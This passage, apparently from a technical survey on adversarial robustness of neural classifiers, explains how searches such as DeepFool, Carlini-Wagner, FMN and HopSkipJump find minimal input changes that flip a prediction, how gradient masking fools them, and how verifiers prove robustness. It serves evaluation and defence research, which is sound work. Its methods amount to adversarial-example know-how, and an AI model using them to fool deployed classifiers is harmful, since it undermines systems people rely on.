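At Q = (−1, 0) the gradient is zero. DeepFool's step would divide by zero, so the method returns nothing, although a flip lies 1.06 away. It fails in the same way at (−0.1, 0), only 0.42 from the boundary. An analyst who recorded "no flip found" for both points would conclude that the network is more stable there than at P. This problem is called gradient masking. The gradient is zero or misleading, so a search that follows it misses flips.

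A non-zero slope can also send DeepFool in the wrong direction. At (0, 1) the margin is 1.5 and falls fastest towards the lower left. DeepFool's first step ends at (−0.75, 0.25), on the flat part of the network, so the search stops. The nearest boundary point, (0.25, −0.25), is to the lower right of the starting point.

Masking can also come from the function whose slope the search follows. Multiplying both category scores by 1,000 leaves the boundary where it was but raises the margin at P to 500, and the softmax confidence rounds to exactly 1. The slope of the usual training loss, which depends on that confidence, shrinks by a factor of more than 10^213, and standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. The margin still has a clear slope, and dividing the margin by that slope still gives a distance of 0.25. This is why many later searches follow the margin instead of the confidence.

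A defence can mask gradients without moving the boundary much. For example, rounding every pixel value before it enters the network makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) point out that every search relies on assumptions about the shape of the problem. When a defence violates those assumptions, the search can fail and the model looks robust. They say this is why stronger searches later defeated the vast majority of published defences.

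In their own measurements on one digit classifier trained to resist changes to its input, a search that follows the boundary changed a median of 94 pixels to cause an error, while another search changed a median of 5. Both searches ran on the same network and images, each with its best settings for each image.

### Searches that also adjust the size of the change

Later searches try to keep reducing the change after they have found a flip. They differ mainly in what they adjust at each step.

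The Carlini-Wagner search combines the two goals in one quantity and moves downhill on it:

‖d‖ + c × max(margin at x + d, 0)

The first term is the size of the change, and the second is a penalty for not having flipped the category yet. The weight c sets how much the penalty counts relative to the size. At P, moving down by a small amount t adds t to the first term and subtracts 2ct from the second, so the search stays where it is if c is below 0.5 and goes to the boundary if c is above 0.5. The right weight differs from input to input, so the method runs the whole search several times, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure, which makes it slow.

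DDN (Decoupling Direction and Norm) works only in l2 and has no penalty weight. At each step it changes the direction of d by following the slope, then rescales d to a set length. If the resulting point has a different category, the set length shrinks for the next step, and otherwise it grows. The search moves back and forth across the boundary while the slope turns it towards closer parts.

FMN, the Fast Minimum-Norm search of Pintor and colleagues, extends this idea to l0, l1 and l-infinity. Each step has two parts:

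1. Adjust the limit on the size of the change. Before the first flip, the limit is the present size plus the first-order estimate of the remaining distance. After that, it shrinks by a small percentage whenever the current point has flipped and grows by the same percentage whenever it hasn't. The percentage itself shrinks during the run, so the oscillation dies down.
2. Move the point down the slope of the margin. If it has gone past the limit or out of the valid range, bring it back.

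DDN forces the change to have exactly the set size. FMN drops this requirement, which would hamper the search in norms that favour changing only a few features. On many of the networks that Pintor and colleagues tested, FMN came within 10 percent of its final result after 10 to 30 evaluations of the network.

The measured distance also depends on settings such as the step length. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the Carlini-Wagner search gave a median l2 distance of 0.67 when each image had its own best settings and 0.86 when all images shared one setting. The corresponding medians for FMN were 0.61 and 0.67. Running only the Carlini-Wagner search with shared settings would therefore have overstated the median distance by at least 40 percent.

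### Searches that use only the category

Some searches need only the category the model returns, not slopes or scores. They are suited to models behind a web service, and to trees and other models that have no useful slope. They start from an input that the model already puts in a different category, which can be an ordinary example from the data.

Suppose the search for the flip nearest to Q starts at (1, −1), which the example network assigns to category B. The search first bisects the line between the two points. It tests the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different categories, and repeats. Ten halvings locate the crossing to within about 0.002. The crossing is at (0, −0.5), which is 1.12 from Q. The search then follows the boundary towards Q, ideally until it reaches (−0.25, −0.75), at a distance of 1.06. The flat region around Q does not affect the search, because it does not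 use slopes.

Two well-known methods follow the boundary. Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2018, tries small random moves that bring the point slightly closer to the original input, and keeps a move only if the category remains different from the original's. HopSkipJump estimates the direction that leads most directly across the boundary. It tests many small random changes around a boundary point and averages them, reversing the sign of those that don't lead to the other category. It then moves some way in the average direction and bisects back towards the original input. At (0, −0.5), that direction is to the lower right. A move to (0.5, −1) followed by bisection towards Q gives a crossing at (−0.1, −0.6), which reduces the distance from 1.12 to 1.08 in one round.

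Estimating a direction from categories alone takes many evaluations, and a search that stops early can end far from the minimum. The search that overstated distances by a factor of 35 on the spam-page trees used only categories. Other methods, such as BB (Brendel and Bethge) and FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), also follow the boundary but use the network's slopes. They need fewer evaluations but are again vulnerable to masking.

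### Restarts and target categories

All these searches return upper bounds on the distance to the nearest flip because they test a limited number of points and stop at any local minimum they reach, where every small move along the boundary leads farther from the input. A neural network's boundary can have several local minima, and a search's output doesn't show whether the one it found is the nearest flip.

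One remedy is to restart the search from several random points near the input and keep the flip closest to the input. Suppose DeepFool restarts from random points in the square that extends 1 in each direction from Q. Three quarters of the starts land on the flat region, and another eighth land where the slope leads back to it. The remaining eighth lead to a flip between 1.06 and 1.28 from Q, provided that the analyst moves any start that is already past the boundary back towards Q. Ten restarts therefore have a 74 percent chance of finding at least one flip, where the single run from Q found none.

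The other remedy is to run a separate search for each target category. An ordinary search tends to move toward whichever category looks closest at the start. With ten categories, nine searches with different targets can reach parts of the boundary that the ordinary search never approaches. If a search reaches a category other than its target, the result still counts, since any change of category is a flip.

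A single set of searches gives robust accuracy for every size of change. Robust accuracy at a given size is the share of inputs whose distance is greater than that size, with misclassified inputs assigned a distance of zero. Plotting this share against size gives the robustness curve. Since a distance found by search is never too small, any error makes the curve too high, and more searching can only lower it.

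### How close the searches come to the minimum

On small networks, researchers can prove what the smallest possible change is and compare it with the change a search finds. Carlini, Katz and colleagues did this for the Carlini-Wagner search in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017). They trained a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units, and a second version with adversarial training. For ten images and each of the nine wrong categories, they ran the search, then used a verification program to find the smallest change that leads to that category, to within 0.001.

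| Network and norm | Cases in which the program finished | Average size from search | Smallest possible size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, l-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Adversarially trained, l-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| Adversarially trained, l1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 |

The smallest change was on average 11.6 percent smaller than the search result in each of the l-infinity rows and 6.3 percent smaller in the l1 row. For the ordinary network in l1, the program finished in only six cases, too few for a conclusion. But in many cases the smallest change was 30 or 40 percent below the search result, even on networks this small, because the slope at the original image had led the search away from the nearest flip and into a local minimum. Taking random steps before restarting the search did not help much. When the search did badly for one target category, it often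 did badly for others on the same image, so several results that agree are not independent confirmation.

These figures cover one type of search on tiny networks, and only the cases that the program could solve. For larger networks, researchers compare searches with each other instead. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, tested 102 implementations of 20 slope-based searches on nine image classifiers, with at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. For each image they kept the smallest flip that any of the searches found. The robustness curve from these smallest flips is the lowest that the pool can produce, and later work calls it the attack frontier. They then scored each search by how close its own curve came to it:

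optimality = (A_box − A_search) / (A_box − A_frontier)

A_search and A_frontier are the areas under the two curves, up to the size at which the frontier reaches zero. A_box is that size multiplied by the model's accuracy on unchanged images, which is what A_search would be if the search found no flips. A search scores 1, or 100 percent, if it matches the frontier everywhere, and 0 if it finds no flip within the range.

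An attack can have an optimality of 97 percent even if it misses some of the best known distances by more than 3 percent or finds no flip for some inputs. Suppose the test set consists of P, R and Q, all correctly classified, and their best known distances are 0.25, 0.29 and 1.06. DeepFool finds a flip at 0.25 for P, one at 0.33 for R and none for Q. Its optimality is still 97 percent, because the frontier reaches zero at 1.06 and the areas are measured only up to that distance.

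For l2 changes to CIFAR-10 images, DDN scored 92.9 percent and FMN 90.8 percent. DeepFool scored 40.6 percent in one library and 32.3 percent in another, though the higher-scoring version took about a thirteenth of DDN's time. DeepFool is still useful for a quick estimate, but its distances are loose by current standards.

Differences in code mattered almost as much as differences in method. APGD (Auto-Projected Gradient Descent), a strong search that follows the slope within a fixed size limit, scored 91 percent for l1 changes in its authors' code but 26 percent in another library. By default, that library used five random starts instead of one, which used up the permitted evaluations before the search could try smaller sizes. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that made some searches crash. A reported boundary distance is hard to interpret unless the report names the method,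 the software and its settings.

### AutoAttack and "Adversarial Frontiers"

RobustBench, the usual reference for robust image classifiers, is a public ranking by robust accuracy at one fixed size of change, which for CIFAR-10 is 0.5 in l2 and 8/255 in l-infinity. It relies on AutoAttack, which runs four searches in a fixed sequence: two versions of APGD, FAB, and Square, which uses the model's scores but not its gradients. Using different searches protects against some failures of individual ones. But AutoAttack reports only whether it found an error within the given size, not the distance to the nearest error. Its result also doesn't show how much a better search would lower the robust accuracy.

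In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) address both problems by pooling seven searches for the smallest change, including DDN, FMN and a version of APGD that they adapted for this purpose. Most of the searches also ran with five random restarts, and all ran with each of the nine most likely wrong categories as a target. They evaluated 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for the large photograph collection ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each model and norm.

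Running the whole pool on every new model would take a lot of computation, so Scionis and colleagues selected combinations that need less. They started with no searches and repeatedly added whichever search, or extension of a search, raised the average optimality most per extra evaluation. They selected the combinations using 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13. In the combinations with a budget of 12,000 evaluations per image, restarts and target categories use 72 to 85 percent of the budget, depending on the norm, and the basic run of each search uses the rest.

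To compare whole curves, they ran AutoAttack at ten sizes for each model and drew straight lines between the results. The table gives the number of test models, out of 13, on which the 12,000-evaluation combination did at least as well as AutoAttack. In the last two columns, "standard size" means the size at which researchers normally run AutoAttack.

| Norm | Optimality over the whole curve | Robust accuracy at the standard size | Average difference in robust accuracy |
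|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower than AutoAttack |
| l2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| l-infinity | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Every robust accuracy figure is an overestimate, so a lower figure means a stronger search. The clearest gain is in l2. On one ImageNet model, AutoAttack left 20.3 percent of images correctly classified, and the new combination left 15.5 percent. AutoAttack therefore overestimated that model's robust accuracy by at least 4.8 points. In l-infinity, the norm that most defences and evaluations use, AutoAttack remains slightly stronger at its standard size.

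The comparison over whole curves favours the new combinations because, unlike AutoAttack, they come from the pool that defines the frontier, and because Scionis and colleagues chose them to maximise this index. They also use more evaluations than a single AutoAttack run, which took between 192 and 7,006 on the test models. The extra evaluations don't explain the l2 result, however, because with 4,000 evaluations the combination already matched or beat AutoAttack at the standard size on all 13 models. A full curve from AutoAttack also requires a separate run for each size.

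The frontier is only the best result from this particular pool of searches. The selected combinations reached an average optimality of 98.9 to 99.6 percent on the test models in the three norms, so they lose little compared with running the whole pool. How close they come to the true boundary distance is unknown, because nobody knows that distance for these models. Adding a new search could lower the frontier and every score. All the searches in the pool are also gradient-based. Scionis and colleagues state that the pool can't faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients, and on such a model all the searches could fail together while the index stays close to 100 percent.

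### Robustness curves that cross

Scionis and colleagues found that the ranking of models by robustness often changes with the perturbation size. At the standard l2 size of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 model classified 71.1 percent of images correctly under AutoAttack and another classified 58.9 percent correctly, but the second was more accurate at larger sizes. The first had been adversarially trained against l-infinity perturbations only, and the second against l1, l2 and l-infinity perturbations together.

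They recomputed AutoAttack's rankings at ten sizes. In l2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places over this range, and in l-infinity all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. A model can change places over a fraction of a point, so these counts are little guide to how large the differences are. But a 12-point gap that later reverses is too large to dismiss for that reason.

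To avoid choosing a size, Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index. It compares each model with an ideal one whose distance for every image is the largest that any of the compared models achieved. The index is the area under the real model's curve divided by the area under the ideal model's curve. In l2, the two models above score almost the same, with 59.5 percent for the first and 60.4 percent for the second. The index averages over all sizes, including some that may not matter for the application. For example, a bank that expects input errors of at most 0.3 doesn't need to know how a model performs at 2. The index also depends on which other models are in the comparison.

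Rankings depend even more on the norm than on the perturbation size. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first in l-infinity was 16th of 20 in l2, and the one that ranked first in l1 was 16th in l-infinity. A claim that one model is more robust than another is incomplete without the norm and the range of perturbation sizes.

Because more searching can only lower a curve, testing can sometimes stop early. If a new model's curve after 4,000 evaluations already lies below an established model's curve after 12,000, Scionis and colleagues advise rejecting the new model without further tests. However, both curves are upper bounds, and a better search might lower the established model's curve more than the new model's, so the comparison cannot prove which model is more robust. Proving that would require a certified radius for the inputs of the model that is supposed to be better.

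### Measuring distance in units of experimental error

None of the standard norms takes account of how accurately someone has measured the input. In experimental physics that accuracy is often known, and it can supply the scale. Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, measure the size of a change as

η = the average over all features of ((new value − measured value) / σ)²

where σ is the measurement uncertainty of the feature. A change in which every feature moves by one uncertainty has η = 1. The search then minimises η plus the square of the original category's score, so it flips the category only if the gain is worth the implausibility of the change. Multiplying all the uncertainties by a factor s makes changes cheaper, and the value of s at which the category flips serves as a measure of robustness. A flip at s = 1 or below means that the known measurement error could account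 for it.

Flek and colleagues applied this method to IceCube, a detector in a cubic kilometre of ice at the South Pole. In 2024 the IceCube collaboration reported seven events that looked like tau neutrinos, a rare type that at these energies comes almost entirely from outer space. The collaboration expected about 0.5 of the seven to be something else. Neural networks had helped select the events from images of the light signals. Flek and colleagues assumed an uncertainty of 10 percent for each pixel and changed only pixels with a recorded signal. One event changed category even with changes smaller than this. The other six changed only at about s = 10, which would require errors as large as the signals, and the experiment rules out errors of that size.

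Simulated events support this reading. Events the network had wrongly labelled as tau neutrinos typically changed category at s = 1 or below, while correctly labelled ones needed much larger values. Finding one fragile event among the seven is also consistent with the expected background of 0.5 events. Nobody knows the true category of any of the seven. The result doesn't show that the fragile event was mislabelled, but it gives physicists a reason to examine that event more closely.

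MiniFool may have missed flips at s = 1 for the six stable events, since its search gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest flip. It follows the slope of the network's score, which can be nearly flat when the score is already close to 1. The formula also treats errors in different pixels as independent. Flek and colleagues give a version for correlated errors, but using it requires knowing how the errors are correlated. They also tested a second network, which identifies particle jets at the Large Hadron Collider from more than 600 quantities, but they had no reliable uncertainties for these inputs. Without them, s can still rank events by how easily they flip, but it doesn't show whether a flip is within measurement error.

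## The shape of the boundary around an input

Two inputs can be the same distance from the decision boundary even if the boundary is close to one input in a single direction and to the other in dozens. A filter that removes one harmful pattern from an image helps if the boundary is close only in the direction of that pattern, but does little if the boundary is just as close in many other directions.

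In the two-input network, the boundary near P = (1, 0) is a horizontal line 0.25 below P. At an angle of 60 degrees to the shortest path, the distance to the boundary doubles to 0.5. A move directly left or right runs parallel to the line and never reaches it. How fast the distance grows with the angle depends on whether the boundary is flat or curved.

### Curvature

Curvature measures how sharply a line or surface bends. At each point of a smooth curve, one circle fits the curve best, and the size of the curvature is 1 divided by that circle's radius. By the convention used here, curvature is positive where the boundary bends around the input, like the wall of a round room seen from inside, and negative where it bends away, like a round pillar seen from outside. The table compares three boundaries in two dimensions, all at a distance of 1 from the input.

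| Boundary | Curvature | Distance at 30 degrees to the shortest path | Distance at 90 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle of radius 1 around the input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Straight line | 0 | 1.15 | never reached |
| Circle of radius 1 in front of the input | −1 | 1.73 | never reached |

At the nearest boundary point, positive curvature can't exceed 1 divided by the distance, because a tighter bend would bring the boundary even closer.

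A surface can bend differently in different directions. A saddle curves up from front to back and down from side to side. The principal curvatures are the values in a set of perpendicular directions along the surface, which include its strongest bends. With n features there are n − 1 of them, so a CIFAR-10 image has 3,071. For a direction v of length 1 along the boundary:

curvature along v = −(v·Hv) / ‖∇m‖2

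The matrix H of second derivatives of the score margin m describes how fast the slopes of m change. The boundary's principal curvatures are the eigenvalues of −H/‖∇m‖₂ restricted to directions along the boundary.

In the example network, the boundary is two straight pieces that meet at (0.25, −0.25). Its curvature is zero on both pieces and undefined at the corner. The boundary of any network built from max(0, ·) units also consists of flat pieces, so to measure curvature, researchers either replace these units with smooth ones or estimate the bend from slopes at nearby points.

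### Close flips in many directions

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, examined 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each category, all of which their networks classified correctly. They used two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. For each image, they proceeded as follows:

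1. Search for the smallest l2 change that flips the category and keeps every pixel valid.
2. Search again, allowing only changes at right angles to all those found so far, and repeat until there are 50.
3. Draw 100 random directions that combine the changes found so far, and locate the boundary in each by bisection. Do this for sets of up to 50 changes.

Their appendix gives the accuracy of both ResNet-50 versions at several sizes of change in each of the first ten directions. Dividing each figure by the accuracy on unchanged images gives the share of originally correctly classified images whose prediction flips only under a larger change in that direction.

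| l2 size | Ordinary, direction 1 | Ordinary, direction 10 | Adversarially trained, direction 1 | Adversarially trained, direction 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 88% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 11% | 88% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 72% | 96% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 81% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 19% |

In the ordinary network, a change of 0.25 is enough to flip 98 percent of the images in the first direction and 89 percent in the tenth. Adversarial training increased the typical distance to the first flip from about 0.1 to between 0.5 and 1. All these distances are upper bounds. The search is also greedy, fixing each direction before it looks for the next, so another set of ten directions might have closer flips.

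The distance keeps growing slowly up to 50 directions, but most of the increase comes in the first few. Along random combinations of these directions, the boundary is usually at a similar distance, though sometimes much farther away. However, Paiton and colleagues counted only combinations that reached the boundary within the valid pixel range. Depending on the number of directions, this excluded up to 60 percent of the combinations for the ordinary network and up to 40 percent for the adversarially trained one. So for valid images, the boundary is not close along every combination of the 50 directions.

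These results count against the idea, attributed to Szegedy and colleagues, that altered images that fool a network are isolated points. They also count against the idea that sharp spikes in the boundary cause such images. Still, 50 directions are under 2 percent of the 3,072 available, which helps explain why random noise rarely reaches a nearby boundary.

Finding flips in more than nine perpendicular directions doesn't by itself prove that the boundary of a ten-category model is curved, so curvature has to be measured directly. If the surfaces where two categories tie were all flat, an exact search would find flips in at most nine perpendicular directions, because every remaining direction would run parallel to all the surfaces. But a search that misses the exact nearest point picks a slightly tilted direction, and later directions can then reach the same flat surface again.

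On handwritten digits, the distance grows faster at first than on CIFAR-10. In an ordinarily trained network, a change of size 2 changes the label for 98 percent of the digits in the first direction but only 15 percent in the fifth. For CIFAR-10, the size that changes 98 percent of the labels in the first direction still changes 92 percent in the fifth. Most digit pixels are close to black or white, which leaves less room for valid changes. For more than 95 percent of the digits, the search found fewer than 30 directions. The slow growth on CIFAR-10 may therefore not hold for other kinds of data.

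### Adversarial training and flatter boundaries

Paiton and colleagues measured curvature in networks with smooth hidden units, at ten boundary points for each of 50 CIFAR-10 images. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. The boundary curved much more in the directions found by the search than in random ones. In ordinary networks, the average curvature near the images tended to be negative. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, especially near the images, but made less difference in random directions.

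Paiton and colleagues also argue that earlier formulas for curvature are wrong. They tested two of these formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature should be 1 divided by the radius. The first gave errors of up to 150,000 where the correct value was 0.1. The second had an average error that always equalled the correct value divided by the number of dimensions. One extra zero among otherwise correct values would produce this error, and the second formula does return one value too many. So the test gives no reason to distrust its other curvatures.

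The training method mattered more than the architecture. With ordinary training, the two architectures had almost the same distances to the boundary. The adversarially trained WideResNet had larger distances than the adversarially trained ResNet-50, but the details of their training also differed. Both gaps were much smaller than the gap between ordinary and adversarial training. Test accuracy also mattered little. However, both architectures belong to the same family, and the curvature check on the larger one covered only ten images with eight directions each. The comparison does not show whether networks with a very different design have similar boundaries.

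Adversarial training also changed which categories lie nearby. In ResNet-50, the flips from eight of the ten original categories were spread more evenly over other categories than before. In the WideResNet, this was true of only six, and the average increase in evenness was less than half as large, so this effect is less certain than the change in distance.

### How the boundary moves during training

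An earlier study, *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020), tracked the distance throughout training by running DeepFool after every epoch, or full pass through the training data. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, it averaged the distances of 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images after each of 40 epochs.

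Before training, the boundary was very close to the images. The average distance jumped after the first epoch, then declined for the rest of the run. Training and test images showed the same pattern, and so did a network for handwritten digits. Mickisch and colleagues doubt that overfitting is the cause, because the distance fell while the error on test images was still falling. A lack of capacity is also an unlikely cause, since the same architecture kept larger distances when they replaced half of each training batch with adversarially altered images. With this adversarial training, the distance declined much less on Fashion-MNIST and rose slightly on digits.

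Misclassified images were closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones under both kinds of training. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that training penalises errors and so pushes the boundary towards the misclassified images. Once the boundary passes an image, that image is classified correctly but is still close to the boundary, which lowers the average distance for correctly classified images. This explains only part of the decline, because the boundary also moved closer to the other correctly classified images.

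The error in DeepFool's distances may change as a network trains. Mickisch and colleagues recommend checking the trend with stronger searches and with proofs. They also list CIFAR-10 among their data sets but postponed those results to a later version of the paper.

### Features that hold the boundary in place

The training data also determine the directions in which the boundary is close. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues showed this first on artificial data with 100 dimensions, where only one direction distinguished the two categories and the rest contained noise. After training, the median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the informative direction. At right angles to that direction, the nearest point on the boundary was 12.4 away, about five times as far.

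One study restricted DeepFool to image changes of a particular spatial frequency. Low-frequency changes vary gradually across the image, as a shadow does, while high-frequency changes alternate between neighbouring pixels. For networks trained on handwritten digits or ImageNet, the boundary was close for low-frequency changes and much farther away for high-frequency ones. For CIFAR-10, the distances were more even across frequencies.

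To test whether the data or the architecture caused this pattern, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the high and low frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On digits and ImageNet, the directions in which the boundary was close largely moved with the swapped content, though not as an exact mirror image. They also removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. The boundary then became very distant in those frequencies, both in a network trained from scratch on the filtered images and in an existing network trained on them for a few more epochs. Accuracy on unfiltered test images fell by only 2 to 3 points, whereas a network trained on unfiltered images classified only 27 percent of the filtered images correctly. The researchers concluded that a boundary persists in a direction only while the training data contain features there that help to separate the categories.

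This also helps explain how adversarial training can change a boundary so much while changing the training images so little. On CIFAR-10, it changed the images almost entirely in low frequencies, but the distance to the boundary grew most in high frequencies. Changing even a few images can move the boundary near them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced 100 CIFAR-10 training images with versions that DeepFool had pushed across the boundary, kept the correct labels, and continued training. The boundary moved much farther from those 100 images in the directions DeepFool had pushed them, while the distances for 1,000 unmodified images changed far less and accuracy stayed at 90 percent.

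### How much boundary surrounds the data

Boundary volume measures how much boundary a region contains, rather than how close the boundary comes to one input. In two dimensions it is simply the length of the boundary, and a winding boundary has more of it than a straight one. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimate it from the share of points that lie within a tiny distance ε of the boundary. These points form a thin layer with a thickness of 2ε, so for small ε:

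boundary volume ≈ volume of the layer / 2ε

For example, a square with sides of length 1 around P contains a piece of boundary of length 1. With ε = 0.01, the layer takes up 2 percent of the square, and dividing its area (0.02) by its width (0.02) gives the correct length. A square of the same size around Q contains no boundary.

In high dimensions, Burfitt and colleagues draw 100,000 random points and use a fast one-step search to estimate the share that have a change of predicted class within ε. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the number of points, not the number of dimensions, but it tends to be too low because the search can miss changes. They also measure ε in l-infinity, although the formula requires l2. They argue that this multiplies all results by about the same factor, which holds if the boundary faces in effectively random directions. For a flat boundary, the factor is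 the l1 norm of the weights divided by their l2 norm, so a network that relies on a few pixels would have a different factor from one that uses all pixels.

Burfitt and colleagues experimented on small networks with different amounts of dropout, which switches off a random share of hidden units at each training step. They varied this share from 0 to 50 percent, with ten networks for each setting, on images of digits and clothing and on CIFAR-10. They measured the volume in boxes around training images and in boxes around boundary points between images of different categories.

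Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image. In these networks, the volume around training images was lowest at or slightly below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. On clothing images, for example, the volume was lowest at about 30 percent dropout, and accuracy was highest at 30 to 40 percent. The volume between categories generally increased with dropout, even where accuracy was improving. In fully connected networks, which lack these filters, the relationship between volume and accuracy depended on the data set and the training algorithm. On clothing images, their best accuracy coincided with a maximum in the volume between categories.

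Burfitt and colleagues describe volume in their abstract as "inversely proportional" to accuracy for convolutional networks, but their experiments show only that, in a few small ones, low volume around the training images accompanied good performance on new images. For fully connected networks, they count either a minimum or a maximum, in either region, as a match with the best accuracy. With noisy curves, some such matches are likely to occur by chance.

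### Where the findings agree

The best-supported result is that adversarial training moves the boundary away from the data. Paiton and colleagues, Mickisch and colleagues, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues all found this with different searches and networks, and the last group also found it on ImageNet's large photographs. Both Paiton's and Ortiz-Jiménez's groups found that distance depends strongly on direction. Paiton and colleagues' results on curvature and on 50 perpendicular directions, however, come from images of at most 32 by 32 pixels and a handful of networks. The evidence for the decline in distance during training and for the link between volume and accuracy is also limited to small images and few architectures.

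A boundary can be close to an image and still take up little of the space around it, because distance depends only on the boundary's nearest point, while volume depends on the whole region. For example, it can come close in 50 directions and still fill a negligible share of a box with 3,072 dimensions. It is therefore consistent that distances shrank as accuracy improved during training and that the most accurate convolutional networks had the least boundary around their training images. Gradient masking can distort both measurements, making the boundary seem distant in every direction and its volume seem small.

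## Proving that no flip exists within a radius

A search can overlook a nearby flip, so the distances in the last two sections are only upper bounds. Showing that no flip exists within a given radius requires a proof that covers every allowed change to the input. Programs called verifiers attempt such proofs. They finish quickly on some networks and run out of time on others, depending on the network's size and training.

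### The question and its three possible answers

The verification question is whether the score margin is positive for every input in the perturbation set. With ten categories, the winning score must stay above each of the other nine, so a verifier has nine margins to check. A verifier can return three answers:

- **Proved.** The margin is positive throughout the set, so the radius is certified.
- **Counterexample.** The verifier has found an input in the set at which the margin is zero or negative. This input is a flip, and its size is an upper bound on the boundary distance.
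- **Unknown.** The verifier has neither a proof nor a counterexample.

A complete verifier always either proves that no flip exists within the radius or finds one, if it has enough time. An incomplete verifier is faster but may return "unknown" no matter how long it runs. In practice, complete verifiers also return "unknown" when they reach their time limit.

Each query tests one radius, and repeated queries narrow the range that contains the distance. For example, P = (1, 0) in the two-input network has an l-infinity distance of 0.25. An analyst who already knows of a flip of size 0.6 can query 0.3 and get a counterexample, then get proofs at 0.15 and 0.225 and another counterexample at 0.2625. The distance is therefore between 0.225 and 0.2625. This bisection works because a proof at one radius also covers every smaller radius, and a counterexample at one radius is also a counterexample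 at every larger one. If a query returns "unknown", neither end of the interval changes. The analyst can then try to prove a smaller radius and search separately for smaller flips, but the two bounds may never meet.

### Why no known method is fast on every network

A hidden unit max(0, z) is linear on each side of zero. If the analyst knew which units were on and off, the network would be linear, and finding the nearest flip would be a standard optimisation problem like those for nearest-neighbour classifiers. But 300 units have 2^300, or about 10^90, possible on-off patterns, which is too many to check one by one.

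The problem is in fact NP-hard, because a network can encode a well-known logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has a number of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". A solution makes at least one part of every clause hold. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 standing for true, and its margin adds up two kinds of term:

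- For each clause, one unit outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. For the clause above, this unit is max(0, c − a − b).
- For each variable x, two units compute max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between.

This margin is never negative, and it is zero only where the inputs encode a solution. Proving that it is positive for all inputs between 0 and 1 therefore amounts to proving that the puzzle has no solution. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every network would give a fast method for every problem in NP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems with a similar encoding. The set contains 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without, so it can expose a verifier that gives wrong answers.

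NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. One standard test uses 45 networks, each with 300 hidden units, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The first verifier for these networks took days on some queries and didn't finish others. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 queries in this test within the limit of 116 seconds per query.

### Interval propagation

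The simplest proof method computes the range of values that each unit can take. It describes each range by its centre and its half-width. A linear layer with weights W and constants b changes them as follows, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights:

new centre = W × old centre + b
new half-width = |W| × old half-width

The method passes a range through max(0, ·) by applying the function to both ends. If the final range of the margin is entirely positive, no flip exists within the radius. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

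At P with an l-infinity radius r of up to 0.5, the sums x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both range from 1 − 2r to 1 + 2r. The margin subtracts the second unit from the first, so these ranges give it a lower bound of (1 − 2r) − (1 + 2r) + 0.5 = 0.5 − 4r. This is positive only for radii below 0.125, half the true distance. The bound is too low because the first unit reaches its minimum only when x1 is 1 − r and the second reaches its maximum only when x1 is 1 + r, so the two values can't occur together.

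At Q = (−1, 0), the first unit can't fall below zero, and the second can't rise above 2r − 1 once r exceeds 0.5. The lower bound is then 0.5 − (2r − 1), which is positive for every radius below 0.75, the true distance to the boundary. Interval propagation is exact here because a single input, with x1 raised by r and x2 lowered by r, gives the first unit its minimum and the second its maximum.

In deeper networks the error usually grows with every layer, because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

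### Linear bounds

A better method keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, describe a family of verifiers that do this with straight lines. Suppose the input z of a unit lies between l and h. If l is at least zero, the unit outputs z, and if h is at most zero, it outputs 0. Otherwise the unit is undecided, and its output lies between two lines:

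αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l), for any α from 0 to 1

The method then has four steps:

1. Compute the range of every unit's input, layer by layer.
2. Replace each unit by one of its lines, using the lower line where the unit raises the margin and the upper line where it reduces the margin.
3. Starting from the margin, substitute these lines backwards through the layers until only the network's inputs remain.
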